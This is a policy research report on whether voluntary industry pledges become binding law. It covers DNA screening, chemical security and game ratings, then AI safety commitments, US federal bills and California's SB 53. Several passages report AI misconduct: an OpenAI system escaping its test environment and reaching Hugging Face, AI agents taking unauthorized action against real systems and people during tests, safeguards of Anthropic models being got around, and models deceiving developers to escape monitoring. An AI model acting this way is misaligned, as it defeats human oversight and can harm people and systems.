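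Screening gained some legal force in April 2024, when the White House made it a condition of federal funding that life sciences researchers buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screened their orders. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, the first stage was due to start on April 26, 2025, for sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the units that make up DNA. A second stage in October 2026 would have lowered the minimum to 50. On May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days.

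The replacement came 15 months late, on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that funded researchers will have to buy only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified. They must also check who their customers are, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years. After a violation, an institution can lose its funding and be ineligible for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

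The policy is stricter than the one it replaces, but it does not cover privately funded laboratories, so suppliers that sell only to private customers can still ignore it. Trump's 2025 order was meant to extend screening to research without federal funding, which includes an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens.

| Step | Whom it covers | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Industry protocol, 2009 | Members of the consortium | None |
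| US guidance, 2010 | DNA manufacturers | None |
| Funding framework, 2024 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding | Condition of funding, under revision from May 2025 |
| Screening policy, November 2026 | Researchers with federal life sciences funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | Condition of funding, in full from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, 2026 | DNA suppliers, whoever their customers are | None unless enacted |

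Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Senate bill, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, in January. It would order the Commerce Department to issue binding rules. The House bill dates from August 31 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026). NTI, a nonprofit that campaigns for such a law, wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in 2027, after the present Congress has ended. So far, the voluntary pledge has gone 17 years without becoming binding law.

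The voluntary pledge to screen DNA synthesis orders is very well suited to serve as a prototype for law. Companies tested the practice for years, and many now want it to be mandatory. In June 2026, leaders of US DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). Manufacturers that screen also have a commercial reason to want a law, because they compete with others that save money by not screening. Only a small fraction of the more than 700 known providers worldwide have screening that outsiders can identify (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, 2026).

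Support from both parties and from industry has still not been enough to produce a law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes unusual political momentum for screening but lists congressional gridlock among the obstacles. Executive action may also have reduced some of the pressure on Congress, though the sponsors introduced both bills while the 2024 framework was under revision, when the gap was easiest to see.

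Mehta and Hopkins also describe initiatives in the UK, the European Union and New Zealand. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening a legal duty for sellers. EU laws agreed at first reading have recently taken an average of 18 months. At that pace, the Act would be signed around June 2027, and its duties would start later.

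### Chemical plant security

The American Chemistry Council, the industry's main US association, adopted a security code in June 2002, nine months after the September 11 attacks. Members had to assess their plants' vulnerabilities, fix them and have outsiders confirm the work. A chemical security bill was already before the Senate, so the attacks probably led to both the pledge and the later law, with the pledge contributing less to the law than the attacks did.

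Congress authorized the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), a federal program, in October 2006, 52 months after the code. This was close to the 55-month median of the seven earlier cases. CFATS required high-risk plants to report dangerous chemicals, carry out security plans and accept inspections. A researcher counting cases during the next 16 years would have recorded the code as a pledge that became law.

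The program's legal authority was temporary, however. Congress extended it four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) reports that an attempt to bring up the House bill in the Senate failed on July 26. Senators soon left for recess, and the authority expired on July 28.

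Williams Mullen's *EPA Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Lapse* (2024) points out that the regulations stayed on the books but nobody could enforce them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, says in *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Statutes* that it could no longer inspect plants, make them report their chemicals or hold them to their security plans. The program also stopped vetting people for terrorist ties, according to Bloomberg Law's *Terrorist Vetting, Chemical Oversight Skipped Under Rule Gap* (2023).

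The chemical distributors' association protested that the lapse left plants to face national security threats "on their own", according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*. A loss of industry support therefore did not cause the lapse. Congress does not appear to have restored the authority by December 2026, more than three years later. Other federal rules still cover accidental chemical releases and port security, but plant security in general again depends on voluntary measures, including the industry's own code.

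The end date matters more here than the level of support. Inaction in the Senate usually leaves existing laws in place, because repealing one takes a new vote, but CFATS had an end date, so inaction ended it. If Congress had an independent 90% chance of approving each extension, the program would have had only a 59% chance of surviving all five decisions (0.9⁵). ARI, an advocacy group, argued in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that only codifying DNA screening would protect it from policy changes between administrations. That is a good argument for a permanent statute, but a much weaker one for a statute that Congress has to keep renewing.

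### Video game ratings

In 1993 senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to create a mandatory federal rating system. That December, more than 100 companies responded with a plan to rate games themselves (Los Angeles Times, *Video Game Executives Aren’t Kidding Around With Ratings System*, 1993). Lawmakers criticized the companies at a hearing the same day. The industry's Entertainment Software Rating Board opened in September 1994, and Congress has not imposed a rating system in the 33 years since the pledge.

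Good evidence suggests that the ratings eventually worked. The FTC found in 2009 that stores were preventing 80% of sales of mature-rated games to minors, according to Game Informer (2009). GameSpot's *ESRB Turns 20, Former US Senator Praises the Group* reported that Joseph Lieberman, who had led the Senate hearings, later said the ratings showed that self-regulation "can be highly effective". The FTC has also called the industry's code the strongest among US entertainment rating systems, according to the industry's association, ESA. ESA has an interest in repeating such praise, but a regulator and a former critic are credible sources for it.

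The timing complicates this account. ESRB's *Evolution, Expansion & Enforcement (or Lack Thereof)*, the rating board's own history, describes the threat of regulation as fading once the system came out, before anyone could know how well it would work. When the FTC first sent children to buy mature-rated games, in 2000, they succeeded 85% of the time, and Congress still did not act. Launching a credible system seems to have mattered more than its early results, as one would expect from the forestalling models.

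Free speech law provides another explanation. Several states restricted sales of violent games to minors, and Vance (2006), in *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance*, defended the ratings at a Senate hearing on such laws and the First Amendment. Courts struck the laws down, and in June 2011 the Supreme Court rejected California's. The realistic time at risk for a ban on sales to minors was therefore about 17 and a half years, and the absence of a ban after that is little evidence of how well the pledge worked.

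Video games and online privacy both count as "no" in a tally of pledges that became law. But game companies largely kept their promises, while most websites were still falling short when the FTC gave up on self-regulation alone. That difference matters to someone deciding whether to seek a pledge, so it helps to record in separate columns how well each pledge performed and whether a law followed.

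### Adding the four cases to the seven

| Pledge | Start | General statute | Time at risk | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video game ratings | December 1993 | None | 33 years so far | Voluntary ratings |
| US online privacy | June 1998 | None | 28.5 years so far | Federal children's law and 23 or 24 state laws |
| Chemical plant security | June 2002 | October 2006 | 4.3 years | Expired in July 2023 |
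| DNA screening | November 2009 | None | 17 years so far | Conditions on federal funding |

In the earlier sample, all seven pledges became law, four of them within five years. With these four added, 8 of 11 became law (73%), and 5 of 11 did so within five years (45%). Only 6 of 11 (55%) have main duties that bind companies in December 2026, because CFATS has expired and the US emergency braking requirement has not yet started.

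Counting the years each pledge went without a law makes a larger difference. The seven successes took a total of about 43 years to become law, a hazard rate of 16% a year. Adding the four new cases, which contribute 83 years and only one law, lowers the rate to about 6% and the chance of a law within five years from 59% to 28%. Ending the video game case in 2011, when the Supreme Court ruled, would raise the yearly rate only to about 7%.

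None of these figures is a usable base rate, because all eleven cases were picked with their outcomes known. Adding ten forgotten pledges would lower the share that became law from 8 of 11 to 8 of 21, or 38%, and there are certainly more than ten. The three open cases show that a pledge can stay in public view for decades without becoming law, even when bills are pending and a regulator or the industry itself is asking for one.

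Records of these transitions should include reversals as well as start dates. Of the eight laws, the chemical security law has expired, and officials have moved to weaken or delay two others, the German supply chain law and the US braking rule. The 2024 DNA framework never became a statute, and a new president ordered its replacement days after its first stage was due. If researchers record only when each duty began, all of these look permanent. Recording end dates too lets them answer both "Will Congress pass a law by 2030?" and "Will the duty be in force in 2030?" In 2002, a forecaster should have predicted that Congress would pass a chemical security law by the end of 2023, but that its duties would not be in force then.

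## AI safety pledges to the White House and what Congress has done since

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the White House about the safety of their AI models. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. More than three years after the first companies signed, Congress has not passed a law to replace the commitments, though two presidents have put legal duties on AI developers without one.

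### Eight promises and how well companies kept them

In the first two commitments, companies promised to have employees and outsiders attack their models (red-teaming) to find dangers such as help with biological weapons or hacking, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. The next two cover security, including protecting unreleased model weights and rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The last four, on public trust, are to mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on what models can do, research harms to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change.

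The July version of the pledges covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company that always trailed the leader could have kept releasing models the pledges didn't cover. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the signing company's own best one.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three: cybersecurity for the weights, a program to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random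 would agree on about half, so the commitments evidently left a lot of room for interpretation.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest (13%), though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September.

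Companies did best where a promise cost them little. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to sell them. Marking AI-made content scored 92%, but companies that make no images or audio got full marks for it, and the average among the eight that do was 84%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arranged to share nonpublic information with the government. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (One passage of the study gives 22.9%, but the individual company scores work out to 17%.)

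A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, and companies may have good reasons to keep their security practices secret. Even a high score may not be due to the pledge, since the study didn't measure what the companies would have done without it.

The study is more useful for judging whether the pledge could serve as a model for a law. Companies promised, for instance, to work on "protecting children". Meta got the point for working with two child protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A promise that vague could not be copied into a statute with penalties. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, both of which a law would also need.

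### A duty that one president created and another ended

On October 30, 2023, three months after the first pledges, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Developers training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the results of their red-team tests and how they protected the model's weights. These duties overlapped heavily with the first three commitments.

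The order gave the department 90 days to start collecting reports. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. Part of the pledge had therefore been binding for about a year. A researcher who counts executive orders as binding rules would have recorded a lag of three months from the pledge to the order and six months from the pledge to the first reports, but would have found no duty left when checking again in February 2025.

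The voluntary commitments outlasted the order, as Wang and colleagues point out, since nobody had withdrawn them. But nobody was monitoring them either.

The executive order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations has survived in bills. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in 2026, uses the same threshold, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The July 2023 pledge had no such number and defined its scope by naming models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. If Congress enacts the threshold, it will have come from the executive order, perhaps through California's SB 53, rather than from anything the companies promised.

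### Intimate images and the TAKE IT DOWN Act

The TAKE IT DOWN Act is the closest Congress has come to turning an AI pledge into law. On September 12, 2024, the White House announced commitments on image-based sexual abuse, which includes AI-made nude images of real people. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, OpenAI and the data provider Common Crawl promised to choose training data responsibly and protect it from such material. All but Common Crawl also promised to test their models to keep them from producing it. Four of the six promised to remove nude images from training data where appropriate.

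Trump signed the Take It Down Act on May 19, 2025, eight months after the September 2024 pledge. The Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Online platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, and the FTC can act against those that don't. Platforms had a year to prepare, so this duty took effect 20 months after the pledge.

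But Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had introduced the bill in June 2024, three months before the White House announced the pledge. The Senate passed it that December, but the House did not vote on it before the Congress ended, so the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The House then passed it 409 to 2.

The companies' promises and the Act also cover different conduct. The companies promised to change how they build models, while the Act punishes people who publish images and puts duties on platforms that host them. A developer that trains a model on nude images would break its promise without breaking this law. A strict count of codified pledges would therefore exclude this case, though a looser count might include it because the law addresses the same harm. Even then, eight months would not be a typical lag, because the legislation was already under way.

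### The fight over state laws

For much of 2025, Congress's debate over AI rules was mainly about whether to stop states from making them. In May, the House passed a large tax and spending bill by one vote that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Supporters argued that different rules in every state would slow American companies in their competition with China. Opponents, including 17 Republican governors, objected that Congress would remove the states' protections without replacing them with federal ones.

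On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the rest of the bill became law three days later. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill gets it a vote, but senators can still remove it and pass the rest. A forecaster in June could easily have overlooked this and given the moratorium the same probability as the bill, which was very likely to pass.

Republican leaders tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill and failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and other agencies to use federal funding to pressure states. The order did not cancel any state law, since a president cannot do that alone. House Democrats responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the order so that states could keep enacting "commonsense safeguards" (Office of Rep. Don Beyer, *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs,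 McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*).

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces Washington's move away from AI regulation. In 2023, OpenAI openly favored licensing for powerful models. Two years later, a federal government worried about overregulation was opposing any state regulation of them. California, New York and Illinois have legislated anyway, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

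### Voluntary reviews and compulsory export licenses

The executive branch changed course in 2026, at least in practice. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2 created a framework for developers to give national security agencies access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the government gets no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release.

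That same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licenses for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards (Mills, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, 2026). The department used an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rulemaking. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the June 12 letter forced Anthropic to withdraw both models until July 1.

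The government took two advanced models off the market ten days after the president had disclaimed any licensing system. It used export control powers delegated by Congress, and no company had pledged anything of the kind. The action arguably had more binding force than most AI safety bills would create, but it did not write a voluntary commitment into law. A forecasting question about whether the US government would stop a frontier model in 2026 would have resolved yes, while one about whether Congress would pass a frontier safety law would still have been open in early December.

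Powers of this kind can also disappear quickly, because the department can withdraw a letter as easily as it sends one. Companies have no published standard for when to expect a letter. A developer might prefer a statute for both reasons.

### From a 269-page draft to the FRONTIER Act

Two days after the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the 269-page draft, which combined federal rules for frontier developers with a three-year override of state laws on AI development. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept such an override, according to the research institute LawAI. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos and its hacking abilities was a reason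 to support the bill.

The draft's two sponsors argued in an op-ed that someone would govern AI regardless, and that the choice was about who would do it and how clearly (Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft met resistance from both the White House and House Democrats. The White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026). The House Democrats' commission on AI came out against the draft within hours (DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Ted Lieu, who chairs the House Democratic caucus, said it left out too many issues and promised a Democratic framework by the end of the year (860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*).

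The draft would have made one 2023 pledge, to watermark AI-generated content, less binding. California's SB 942 requires large AI companies to watermark the images, audio and video that their systems produce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), the draft would have overridden part of that law and asked a federal agency to write voluntary standards instead.

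After taking comments for seven weeks, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), in late July. It sorts developers into three tiers, each of which would also have to meet the duties of those below it. Anyone who trains a model above the 10²⁶ threshold would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an annual independent audit. The third tier covers "very large" developers.

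The 2023 commitments had no penalties. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per day for each violation, such as skipping an audit. The Commerce Secretary could also restrict or suspend a developer's activities when there is an imminent catastrophic risk.

Obernolte argued that the bill would give developers clear rules "without undermining American innovation", and wanted one national standard instead of a patchwork of state ones (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican cosponsor, pointed to an advanced system that had escaped its developer's test environment that same week. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft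 but endorsed the new bill after the sponsors narrowed its override of state law, according to a release on the archive Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI still objected to the remaining override and the lack of a whistleblower channel.

In late August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was pressing for a September committee vote and new language on containing models, after the escaped OpenAI system had reached the AI company Hugging Face (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On September 16, Trahan and Beyer led members of both parties in urging House leaders to act immediately. Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill that would have created a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let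 Washington block unsafe models*).

### The accord of September 29, 2026

Two weeks later, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House's voluntary accord. The signatories include only four of the seven companies that made the first pledges in 2023, with Amazon and Microsoft among those missing. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and backed a rapid expansion of data centers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

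An AI bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, drew an objection on the same day. The timing is consistent with the idea that a pledge can forestall a law, but a single case is weak evidence, especially since Senate bills often face objections.

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's task force, the SI Force. They agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls meant to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for these controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said they will also "aim to" have an independent board committee meet by then to review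 compliance.

These dates make the 2026 accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments. By early February anyone will be able to see which companies have named an auditor. It will be much harder to see what the auditors found because, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies write their own standards and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The accord also has no consequence for failure, unlike the Norwegian and German targets. A missed deadline in January would embarrass a company and give bill sponsors an argument, but would not start any legal process.

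Anthropic was also circulating its own bill. Politico published the draft on October 16, and safety advocates attacked it. The draft would let the government block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would override some state laws. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company said it would revise the wording on state laws. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and, if enacted, could forestall anything stronger. That would fit the forestalling models, though a company might also propose a mild bill because it thinks a strict one has no chance.

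### Three stronger texts in December

After the midterm elections, which gave Democrats control of the next Congress, the proposals became stricter. On November 19 Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and the draft text followed on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs challenged the accord's premise, saying, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Maloy, a Utah Republican, said companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework" before wide release. Both quotes are from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

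Hashim and colleagues compare the SAFE AI Act draft with two others, a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan and the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, an approach close to what OpenAI favored in 2023. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave testing to independent organizations, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government test models itself, against standards it sets.

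The SAFE AI Act would go furthest beyond what companies have pledged to the White House. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of their development, which would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

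The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a smaller bill, takes a much lighter approach to some of the same issues. It would have CAISI track how much AI research is being done by AI systems. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a direct response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for government support in pacing automated AI development. Congress could therefore act on the employees' request before it legislates on the companies' own promises.

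### Overriding state laws, from 2025 to 2026

The largest change over these two years is in what the proposals would do to state laws.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws | New federal duties for developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House moratorium | Blocks most of them for ten years | None |
| June 2026 | Great American AI Act draft | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Rules for frontier developers |
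| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Overrides them in three specific functions | Safety frameworks, audits and incident reports |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | Overrides them | Duty of care, with a federal power to block models |
| October 2026 | Anthropic's draft | Overrides some of them | Outside evaluation, with blocking only through a court |
| December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Stronger state laws survive | Testing, with a federal power to block models |

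Hashim and colleagues call the last step a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The shift may partly reflect who wrote the three December texts, since all their sponsors except Maloy are Democrats. Obernolte, who introduced H.R. 9925 and wanted a national standard, has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

Supporters of preemption want developers to follow one set of rules instead of many. Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy wants room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Like the long fight over a federal privacy law, the disagreement doesn't follow party lines exactly, as the Senate's 99 to 1 vote in 2025 also showed.

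### What happens to the bills in January

Bills carry over from the first year of a two-year Congress to the second, but not to the next Congress. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act will lapse then if it has not passed them. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day, but each bill would get a new number, return to committee and need new votes in both chambers. The SAFE AI Act would be set back less, because its sponsors have published it only as a draft.

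A bill that lapses at the end of one Congress can still pass quickly in the next. The TAKE IT DOWN Act lapsed in January 2025 and passed the Senate again within a month of being reintroduced. But the Senate had already passed it once, it faced little organized opposition, and senators could approve it without a recorded vote. None of the frontier safety bills has passed either chamber. A forecasting question that specifies H.R. 9925 is very unlikely to resolve yes after January 3, even if Congress enacts the same text under a new bill number in March.

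Democratic control should help the December texts get hearings and committee votes, because the majority picks the committee chairs and decides what reaches the floor. But the texts would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump, whose term runs to January 2029, could veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. The administration has so far preferred voluntary accords and its own discretionary powers, and it has opposed state regulation. A frontier safety law passed in 2027 or 2028 would therefore need either many Republican votes or the president's agreement. To get either, sponsors would most likely have to accept a stronger override of state laws than any of the three December texts contains.

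## States and countries that made AI safety pledges binding

On May 21, 2024, sixteen AI companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish safety frameworks, which describe how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them. Three US states, the European Union and South Korea now have laws that put enforceable duties on the developers of the most capable models. The dates don't support crediting the pledge for all of these laws. On the day the companies made it, the California Senate passed its first frontier safety bill and EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act.

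### What the companies promised in Seoul

The companies announced their commitments at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists the signatories, which include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and Zhipu.ai from China. Their frameworks were due by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

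*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, says that each company's framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain which protections would keep a model below them, and specify in advance what the company would do if the protections fell short. In the extreme case, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also reaffirmed practices that they or their competitors had pledged to the White House in 2023, such as red-teaming and marking AI-made content.

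The promise to halt is the strongest part of the pledge, but each company sets its own thresholds, and a company that sets them high enough will never have to stop. Companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why.

More organizations had joined the commitments by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined nine policies that companies had published since its previous review, looking for components such as capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards against misuse, and conditions for halting deployment. Legislators who wanted to regulate frontier developers therefore had about a dozen working examples to draw on.

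Some supporters of the pledge expected laws to follow. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said in the UK government's announcement that the commitments help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### California's vetoed bill

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 before the Seoul pledge, on February 7, 2024, according to Bustamante. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 on the day the pledge was announced.

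According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards, a way to shut the model down, and reasonable measures against critical harm. It would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, and a new state board would have overseen the rules. If a model caused harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offense.

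The ban on unsafe releases in California's vetoed AI bill resembled what companies had promised in Seoul, except that the state could have judged whether a risk was acceptable. Google, Meta and OpenAI, which had all signed the Seoul commitments, opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Signing the pledge was therefore a poor guide to whether a company would support a similar law.

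SB 1047 passed both chambers in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a rule based on a model's size and cost could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". A forecaster could have read this as a sign that a second, milder bill had a good chance of becoming law.

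That month Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley to lead a working group on the subject. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out in June 2025. It took no position on any bill, but recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Developers would have to publish more about their safety practices, and the state would protect whistleblowers, encourage outside evaluation and collect reports of harmful incidents. The report argued that the industry had not settled on transparency norms by itself, and that this was a reason to make voluntary disclosure mandatory.

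### From the Seoul pledge to SB 53

Wiener introduced his second bill, SB 53, on January 7, 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The state Senate approved the final text 29 to 8 (LegiScan's *CA SB53*). Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country.

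SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Any developer above it must publish a short report on each new model and report serious incidents. The main duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by early 2025 | Publish one, follow it and review it every year |
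| Halting | Don't develop or deploy a model if its risks stay above the company's thresholds | Describe how risk assessments affect decisions to deploy |
| Report on each model | State capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Publish intended uses, risk assessments and their results |
| Outside testing | Use outside red-teaming and explain outsiders' role | Describe the use of outside evaluators |
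| Incidents | No specific promise | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| Whistleblowers | No promise | No retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel |
| AI-made content | Help users recognize it | Not covered |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law may make some promises to halt enforceable, although it does not directly forbid any release. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, the attorney general can sue a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company's framework rules out releasing a model that can help novices make biological weapons until certain protections are in place, releasing the model without those protections would break the law.

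However, the company could first rewrite its framework, and would only have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Companies already revise their commitments unilaterally, and when one weakens its standards, the others have a reason to follow, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. It is also legally unclear what would count as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). A vague framework makes a company harder to sue, so the law may discourage the detailed thresholds that made the pledge useful.

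The $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, at most 0.2% of a "large" developer's annual revenue. The damage to a company's reputation from a state lawsuit might matter more.

SB 53's duty to report incidents goes beyond the pledge, but it is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count if this greatly raises the risk of a catastrophe. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorized action against real systems and people during tests (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). A developer would probably not have to report such an event to California if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived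 its developer. Schwab and colleagues also cite research showing that SB 53 does not require developers to report near misses.

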